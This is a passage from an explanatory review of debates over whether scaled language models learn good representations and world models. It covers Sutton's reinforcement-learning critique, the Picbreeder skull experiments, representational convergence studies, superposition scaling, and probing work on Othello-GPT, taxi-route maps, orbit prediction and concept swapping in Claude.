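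Errors also compound in world models, because they too feed their predictions back in. Assran and colleagues list accumulating error as one of V-JEPA 2's limits. Zholus and colleagues reduced it by training each model on ten steps of its own predictions instead of two, and H-JEPA reduces it by taking fewer, longer steps. A robot can also use its camera to correct its plan after each action. A language model that runs a program and reads the result gets a similar check, so compounding error is a weak reason to prefer video to text.

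### Sutton's objection to imitation

Sutton thinks that text gives a learner no way to find out whether it is right. He told Patel that a language model learns what a person did in some situation and is implicitly advised to do the same. In his view, it can predict what someone would say but not what will happen. A reinforcement learning agent has a reward, so some actions are better than others, and it can test its beliefs against what happens next. Sutton rejected Patel's suggestion that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the world.

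Rewards may arrive very late, so Sutton's agents also learn a value function, which estimates how well things are going. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then raises the estimate to 70% after capturing a piece. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent, that rise reinforces the capture long before the game ends. He thinks an agent can learn in the same way from progress towards a goal ten years away, such as building a company.

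A reward is a single number, but Sutton's agent also learns a model of the world from everything it senses. Despite their different slogans, he and LeCun both want a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. They disagree about how much the learner has to act. LeCun complains that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials", while Sutton sees trying things as the basis of all animal learning.

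He had made the positive case for learning from experience five months earlier with David Silver, his former student and a head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that training on human data has made language models remarkably general, but they expect the next generation of agents to reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that the essay comes from a forthcoming book, *Designing an Intelligence*.

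### The Bitter Lesson turned on language models

Many supporters of scaling cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of language models, so his hostility to these models can look inconsistent. He explains that they use enormous amounts of computation, as the winning methods in the essay did, but also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge, as the losing methods did, and that the supply of this knowledge is limited to what is on the internet. An agent that learns from experience can always collect more data, so he expects such agents to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. His favourite precedent is AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning without human games.

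Rich Sutton also still favors large systems. His new company, Oak Lab, is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning, according to Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In the same interview, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

The main reply is that developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning underlies the recent reasoning models. A model rewarded for each correct proof or working program has a goal and receives feedback, so Sutton's description fits pre-training much better than it fits the finished model.

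Patel argued that imitation also makes this later stage possible, because a model has to get some answers right before it can learn from rewards. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with ten options at each. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. One that has learned from text to choose correctly 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. A value function could also guide a beginner, but its estimates have to be learned too.

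Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. This answer limits what success in mathematics can prove. He also conceded that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but said that in practice it always had, because researchers become attached to it. That is a generalisation from a few fields, and Patel's account of how rewards get started gives a reason why this case might be different.

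Sutton demands learning that continues after release, and reinforcement learning before release doesn't meet that demand. An employee learns what a particular client likes, and Sutton argues that the world is far too big to put all such details into a model in advance. A language model can keep notes in its prompt, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Patel agrees that human-level AI will need to learn on the job, and disputes only that it has to start from a different kind of system.

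Continued training is difficult because new training tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind his "continual backprop" algorithm make this problem "totally curable". If he is right, developers could presumably apply the same ideas to networks first trained on text, and he would have one less reason to start over without text.

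## Whether larger networks form better representations

The positions so far differ on four questions: how good the representations of large networks are, whether they correspond to the world, whether they work beyond the training data, and what has driven recent progress. Test scores can't settle how good the representations are, because two networks can reach the same answers in very different ways.

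### Two networks that draw the same skull

Supporters of scaling tend to assume that a network that performs better must also represent its subject better. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption representational optimism and questions it using two very small networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

One of them comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by altering the networks that generated the parents. Visitors didn't need a goal. If an egg mutated into something like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots.

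A separate network draws each Picbreeder picture, one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The network's units can use functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A unit that computes the bell curve exp(−x²) has the same value at x = 2 and x = −2, so it gives later units a pattern with left-right symmetry.

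To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved one into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to give the right colour at every pixel. The skull it draws looks identical to the original.

Researchers can inspect everything that networks this small compute, because the only possible inputs are positions in the picture, whereas nobody could run a language model on every possible text. A hidden unit's values at all those positions form a picture too. In the evolved network these pictures are orderly: left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's pictures are a patchwork of fine patterns that bear little resemblance to a skull, and their two halves don't match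 until the output layer. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same kind of order in a Picbreeder network that draws a butterfly, whose hidden units are highly symmetric.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, and the picture is still recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture without producing a meaningful variation, and almost always breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but the full set is available online.

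### What "fractured" and "entangled" mean

A simpler example shows how networks with identical outputs can differ in this way. Suppose the brightness of a pixel should equal |x|, its distance from the vertical centre line. Network A computes |x| in an early layer and multiplies it by a weight w. Network B computes a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x), so it uses weight a for the right half of the image and b for the left. If all three weights are 1, the networks give the same output for every pixel. The table shows what happens when one weight rises to 1.5.

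| Network | Brightness at x = −2 | Brightness at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, all weights 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, with w = 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| B, with a = 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Network B's representation is fractured. It stores a single regularity in two disconnected pieces, so a change to one piece doesn't reach the other. A representation is entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another, for example if the units that change hair colour in an image generator also change the background foliage. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. Kumar and colleagues compare this ideal to well-organised software, and a fractured and entangled representation to a program full of copied and pasted code.

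The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically with gradient descent, tends to produce disorderly representations. Its proponents fear this would harm generalisation most where training data are sparse, especially at the frontier of research, because a network that has learned a principle only in pieces may be unable to apply it to an unfamiliar case.

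Creativity would suffer because inventing a variation usually means changing one feature and preserving the rest, as when changing one weight opens the skull's mouth. Further learning would also become less efficient. If separate parts of a network do arithmetic for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in calculus doesn't improve the arithmetic used in physics. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) follows up this concern by comparing Picbreeder networks with fractured ones. The conclusion in its title suggests that better-organised networks would suffer less from the forgetting that Sutton hopes to cure.

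### How far the skull result extends

The experiment shows that perfect output doesn't guarantee an orderly representation. It is much weaker evidence about language models, partly because the network was trained on only one picture. Nothing in that picture indicates that mouths can open or that other skulls are symmetric too, and training rewarded only the correct colour at each position. Training a network to draw millions of skulls would more strongly favour storing their common features once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, but leave this to future work.

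People also guided the network's evolution, and they tend to like regular patterns. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Evolution alone doesn't explain the difference, because in a 2011 experiment the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when its goal was to copy a given Picbreeder image. It is therefore unclear how much of the order came from searching without a goal and how much from human taste. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human users, which might help to separate the two, but it aimed to recreate the conditions for discovery rather than the quality of the original networks' representations.

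*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can reach well-organised solutions on Picbreeder images instead of a patchwork, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. Kumar and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and noted that language models differ from the simple networks they studied in ways that might improve or worsen their representations.

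Their evidence about large models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine every time. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. In both cases the system seemed to have the necessary skill but to apply it only in some contexts. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) reports a related problem with concepts that appear in several forms in the training data, such as a fact stated in both English and Swahili.

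GPT-4 adds the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its separate ways of adding, or that it may have seen enough examples to cover the gaps between them. They are right that better answers can't show which explanation is correct. GPT-3's wrong answers are also only weak evidence of fracture, since a single general procedure could be unreliable with less familiar wording. Finding out whether a model has one procedure or several requires looking inside it.

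### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a more hopeful argument about scale in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Drawing on comparisons between models, they argue that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are pictures and captions, and the real things are the events in the world that both describe.

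Two networks can't usually be compared unit by unit, since they may have different numbers of units and use them differently. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. Suppose a vision model looks at five photographs while a language model reads their captions. For the photograph of a Samoyed asleep on a rug, the results might be:

| Model | Two nearest items |
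|---|---|
| Vision model | Samoyed running in a park; white wolf in snow |
| Language model | Samoyed running in a park; cat asleep on a rug |

The two lists share one item out of two, so the score for this photograph is 0.5. The overall score is the average over all the photographs. A score of 1 means the two models always give the same nearest neighbours, and 0 means they never share any.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the images that the vision models placed close together. Most of the models had trained on only text or only images, so this match is surprising if the two have little in common.

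However, the similarity scores reached only 0.16. The experiment compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item among 1,024 items, so on average the models agreed on about 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would agree on about 0.1 neighbours, so the similarity was far above chance but well below the maximum. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

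"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations of different networks to converge as the networks grow. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must perform many tasks. The representations a larger network can learn are also more likely to include the best one. Finally, the paper argues that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that this preference grows stronger with size.

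They also prove convergence in an idealised world of separate events, for models that learn which observations occur close together. Such a model can learn to make the similarity of two events equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)))

P(a, b) is the probability that the two events occur together, and P(a)·P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If lightning and thunder occur together five times as often as they would if unrelated, their PMI is ln 5, or about 1.6. A model trained on pictures and one trained on words would both learn this number if every event had exactly one picture and one description. Real data don't meet this condition. A picture can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

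"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes its argument as roughly in line with the view that scale is enough for high levels of intelligence, though some methods would need far more data and computation than others. The argument is also relevant to LeCun's case for video, because if text and images lead to the same representation, developers can scale whichever is more convenient.

### Re-tests of the convergence result

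*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity between two networks' representations rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. When the representations have many dimensions and the test has few items, they can score as similar by chance. Deeper networks also have an advantage because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models provide 144 pairs to choose from, and two 48-layer models provide 2,304.

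They corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is accidental. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a small model might score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one 0.48 with a threshold of 0.35. The large model has the higher uncorrected score, but both corrected scores are 0.20.

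Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language models' ability and linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for similarity measured by nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

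Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the neighbour result too, because it came from only 1,024 items. If a collection contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbours in both models will be the other cars, because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

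Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million items. When they compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test was not simply too hard. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. The earlier studies had used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so they had measured agreement about broad categories.

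The trend linking ability to similarity has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original small collection. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models stayed fixed, which may have limited the scores, although the result was the same with four versions of the vision model.

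Agreement between language and vision models rose as captions grew longer, but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words with part of the gap remaining. Different language models produced closely matching orders of items within a category, as did different vision models, which suggests that each type of model learns a consistent order of its own. This weakens the idea that text can stand in for images and is compatible with LeCun's position, but it doesn't show that the visual order is more useful for general intelligence.

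Even strong agreement between models would not establish that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that they can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations alone can't determine what a representation is about. For instance, if wolves nearly always appear in snow in the training data, a pattern that responds to wolves may equally stand for "wolf or snow", and two models trained on similar data could share this ambiguity. The paper recommends examining how models use their representations in tasks.

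### Why wider networks have lower error

Neither line of research explains why larger networks predict better. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation based on how much a network can store. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. The length of these vectors is called the model's width. Superposition means letting the vectors for different features overlap, so that the model can store more features than its width.

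In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three features could have vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If only the first feature is present, the network correctly reads it as 1 but also reads the second as 0.5 instead of 0. The squared error from this interference is 0.25.

More dimensions leave more room. If ν vectors of length one share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

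(ν − m) / (m·(ν − 1))

For three vectors in two dimensions, this gives 0.25, as in the example. For 50,000 vectors, the minimum is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the minimum is close to 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves it.

Liu and colleagues tested the consequences in a toy model that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list from them. They made some features more frequent than others and adjusted the training to control how many features the model stored. With weak superposition, the model stored only the most frequent features, and how the reconstruction error changed with m depended on how common the ignored features were. With strong superposition, it stored all the features with some overlap, and the error fell in proportion to 1/m unless a few features were much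 more common than the rest.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the models' token vectors overlapped and that the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law for Chinchilla.

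At the first of these rates, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grows as about m^2.52, so doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters. This helps to explain why steady improvements from scaling require such large increases in model size. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because adding width is inefficient.

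The match in exponents is encouraging, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues mention a model without superposition in which error also falls as 1/m, because many parameters do the same job with some noise and their errors average out. They think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats the match as a reason to test whether interference predicts how loss changes when researchers alter network width or feature frequencies.

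The toy model also has no transformer layers, so it represents how a network stores features but not the processing that combines them. Liu and colleagues expect this processing to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added depth. They did not study the effect of more training data.

### Do the three results conflict?

These studies mostly measure different things. Huh and colleagues measured which items a network places close together, and Liu and colleagues measured how much its stored features interfere. Kumar and colleagues looked at how a network builds its output and the effect of changing a weight. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

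For example, the two skull networks produce identical images, so their output layers have the same nearest neighbours. A comparison that included those layers and reported the best match, as studies of convergence often do, would show perfect agreement despite the difference in how the networks draw the skull. High similarity between large models is therefore poor evidence against fracture.

Superposition also differs from fracture, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that one causes the other. The three vectors in the plane overlap, but each feature is stored only once. Network B stores the same regularity twice, in two units that never interfere because one is always zero. Greater width can reduce interference without merging such duplicates. Liu and colleagues say that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in how well they reason or learn from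 rewards.

Researchers disagree about whether networks prefer simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect them to, especially as they grow, but the trained skull network learned a fragmented representation even though the same layers could hold a much simpler one. Their argument about tasks may explain this, since drawing one skull imposes few constraints. Training on growing numbers of skulls would test that explanation. If it is right, changing a single weight should increasingly alter both halves of the skull together. If the changes remain chaotic while the drawings stay accurate, more data will have improved what the network can draw without improving how it represents a skull.

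## Whether language models represent the world or only patterns in text

Some sceptics think that every language model, however large, represents only which words tend to go together. This could be true even of a network that stored every regularity once and kept its features separate. The sceptics' argument is philosophical, but since 2022 researchers have tested related claims by looking inside networks for representations of a game board, a street map and a law of physics.

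### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020). *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute behind it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of a language, such as sounds or marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given only form, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

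In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk, but when A reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the objects they refer to.

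Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This shows that Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to which questions a system will get wrong once it has trained on enough text. It doesn't refute their argument, because the chatbots' training text contains plenty of such advice and the octopus had never come across any.

A common reply is that the world shapes what people write. If A's messages about storms tend to precede B's complaints about a leaking roof, the octopus could predict the complaints better by keeping track of the weather, even though it has never felt rain. Gwern made a similar argument for language models, and the partial convergence between text and image models gives it limited support. People also learn many terms, such as "neutron star", purely from other words, and can still reason about the things they refer to. Bender and Koller could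 answer that people explain "neutron star" with words such as "heavy" and "small", which they first learned by handling things.

They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that pair words with something else, such as images. Developers now train leading models on images as well as text, so the argument no longer fully applies to those models. It still leaves open whether a network that receives only sequences of symbols builds an internal model of whatever produced them, a question that experiments can address.

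### Reading a fact and testing its use

The basic tool is the probe, the small classifier that Zhang and colleagues used to see what information each level of H-JEPA had kept. Researchers run the network on many inputs without changing its weights and, for each one, record the vector h at some layer and the correct answer. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only w and b. If the probe is then right about new inputs, the vector contains that information in an easily readable form.

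A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and has to output x1. If its first hidden unit copies x1 and its second copies x2, a probe can read x2 perfectly, even though the weight from the second unit to the output is zero.

Researchers can edit a representation to test whether the output depends on it. If they change the second hidden unit from 3 to 7, the output stays the same, but if they change the first, the output changes accordingly. In a large network, they alter a vector so that it represents a different fact, run the remaining layers as usual, and check whether the output changes to match the new fact. They also try comparable random edits, because almost any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow.

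### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network had eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It received lists of moves, without the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. It was also accurate in games with an opening that the researchers had removed from the training data, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

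Probes could read from the network's vectors whether each square of the Othello board was empty, black or white. Li and colleagues then edited the vectors to represent a different board. Suppose a line contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. If an edit makes the middle disc black and no other line makes the move legal, the network should stop predicting it. The predicted moves changed to suit the edited boards, including boards that no real game could produce.

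Linear probes had worked poorly, which left some doubt about whether the more complex probes were computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained the poor results. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and this switches every turn while the disc's colour stays the same. A linear probe for "mine" works throughout the game, but a probe for "black" would need opposite weights on alternate turns.

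Later work has extended these results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and reports up to 99% accuracy in linking what they learned to the board without labelled examples. The models also learned very similar board features. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a full list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers can see.

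### Maps in ordinary language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar structure in the Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They gave the models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks. Linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, that were not in the probes' own training data.

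This was mainly evidence about what a probe can extract. Text itself also carries a good deal of geography, since writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together. Gurnee and Tegmark cite older research by Max Louwerse and a colleague, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A map recovered from words may therefore describe a place that never existed. Bender and Koller could accept all these probe results and still say that the model has learned only how names relate to one another.

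### A bad map or a lost driver?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable result. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as N or SW. The best model, trained on random walks, gave legal turns 99% of the time. The researchers then drew the map that its routes implied, starting from the real intersections and adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. The map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations.

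To test whether a few errors could explain this, the researchers added errors at the same rate to real routes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. The model also did badly when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

All of these tests used the model's outputs, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from the model's vectors with at least 90% accuracy. A linear formula also recovered latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A network of the same design with random weights scored about 0.53, so a probe's score means little without a comparison.

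The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the vector for the taxi's true intersection and added the vector for an intersection from which a different turn led to the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the model output the turn that was correct for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time with the vectors of random intersections.

They trace the model's errors to it losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its vector space, so their representations overlap, as in the superposition described earlier. When the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active one. Training rides began 9 moves from the goal, but half of the test rides began 32 or more moves away. The signal dropped sharply in states where the taxi had already made 60 moves and was still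 at least 20 from its goal, which were more than 50 times as common in the tests as in training.

Most such mistakes don't immediately lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. If the model confuses two crossroads that both allow N, S and E, its next turn will be legal either way. A legality score of 99% is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks its location.

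Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Score for treating two routes to the same place alike | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The correction removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves but only a quarter of the failed detours. Errors in tracking its position therefore explain many of the model's failures, but not all.

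The favourable result also applies only to models trained on random walks. A model of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, passed the 90% test for only 17.1% of intersections. Predicting nearly shortest routes presumably requires little knowledge of the other streets. Varied data helped more than size. A much narrower random-walk model, with vectors of 384 numbers instead of 1,600, had a map of similar quality and got lost less often.

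The training objective also made a difference. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, an idea close to LeCun's. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two narrow models, a probe for the streets was right 94.8% of the time on the model trained with this extra objective and 81.9% on the one trained without it.

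### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict what happens next without representing why it happens. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m1·m2/r².

Their method, the inductive bias probe, is to give a trained model a small amount of data about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. A model that already organised its knowledge around forces should need only a few examples to predict the force on a planet. This model predicted the force poorly, and the formula the researchers found to describe its predictions was a nonsensical law.

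Kepler's older description of orbits shows how this can happen. A planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If the Sun's position is known, three positions of the planet are enough to fix the ellipse, and the rule about areas gives the timing. A network could learn to continue orbits in roughly this way without representing any force. This would be of little use for predicting the path of a rocket that fires its engine, because the rocket leaves the ellipse.

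More data did not obviously help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravitational forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. According to its subtitle, inductive biases guide which world model a transformer learns, which would support the view that designers must supply some assumptions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also found that models with better results on their probe did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the same underlying world. Failing the probe therefore matters even to someone who cares only about performance.

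### Swapping concepts inside Claude

The taxi and orbit models are tiny compared with commercial chatbots, and each deals with a single subject. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own much larger systems. They looked for concepts that a model uses while working out an answer but never writes down.

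Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is built from the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that describes how a small change in the vector at a middle layer affects the vector at the final layer. The researchers averaged this matrix over a thousand prompts, including the effects on later positions in each text, and multiplied it by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores. This gives each token a direction in the middle layer. Pushing the vector in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

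Researchers can also swap two concepts. If a vector contains three units of the "spider" direction and none of "ant", the swap gives it three of "ant" and none of "spider", and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The table shows some results.

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet that rhymes with "night" | Fight to light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
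| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model must have supplied the concept itself. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials. This swap took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8", which suggests that the swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

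Gurnee and colleagues also found a clear example of the difference between what can be read from a model's internal states and what the model uses. They built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. The part of the vector that the lens could describe in words carried only 10% to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the part the lens could describe fixed. Most of what a probe would find in these vectors apparently had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

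In the last row of the table, the model kept writing fluent Spanish after the edit, so its fluency didn't depend on the representation it used to name the language. Similarly, suppressing the most active of these word directions made questions with several steps almost impossible for the model but hardly affected its results on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Fluent text is therefore poor evidence that a model is reasoning with concepts, as sceptics have long said, but the same model does reason with them when a task requires it.

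The study measured how edits changed outputs. Its claim that these representations form a "global workspace", comparable to the one that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought, is an inference. Anthropic invited outside comments, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory about the brain, called the finding a landmark but noted that Claude largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that maintains a workspace in the brain. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another commentator, was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate steps but took no strong view on the comparison with the brain.

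Nanda also reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, which matters because Anthropic was studying its own products. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence for separate steps may be weaker there.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it returns them as an unstructured list. If it returns "John", "loves" and "Mary", it does not show who loves whom, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about sets of active features. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well have further structure that the lens misses.

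### What would count as a world model

Beckmann and colleagues use two conditions from philosophy to decide whether a system has a model of something. The structure of its representation must match the structure of what it represents, and the system must use that match. By this standard, Othello-GPT has a model of its board, and the taxi model trained on random walks has a model of Manhattan. In two studies, Keyon Vafa and colleagues in effect require more. The model must behave consistently however it reached a situation, and what it has learned must carry over to new tasks. The taxi model does not reliably meet the consistency requirement, and the orbit model fails to carry over what it learned.

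Better maps would not answer Bender and Koller's objection, because a map that matches Manhattan's structure would also match any other city with the same pattern of streets. Someone who thinks that what a representation is about depends on what caused it can say that the map is of Manhattan because the training routes came from there. But Bender and Koller want a connection to what speakers intend, which no probe measures. LeCun's world models are connected more directly to physical things, since they learn from camera images and the results of a robot's actions, but a robot arm's experience is very narrow.

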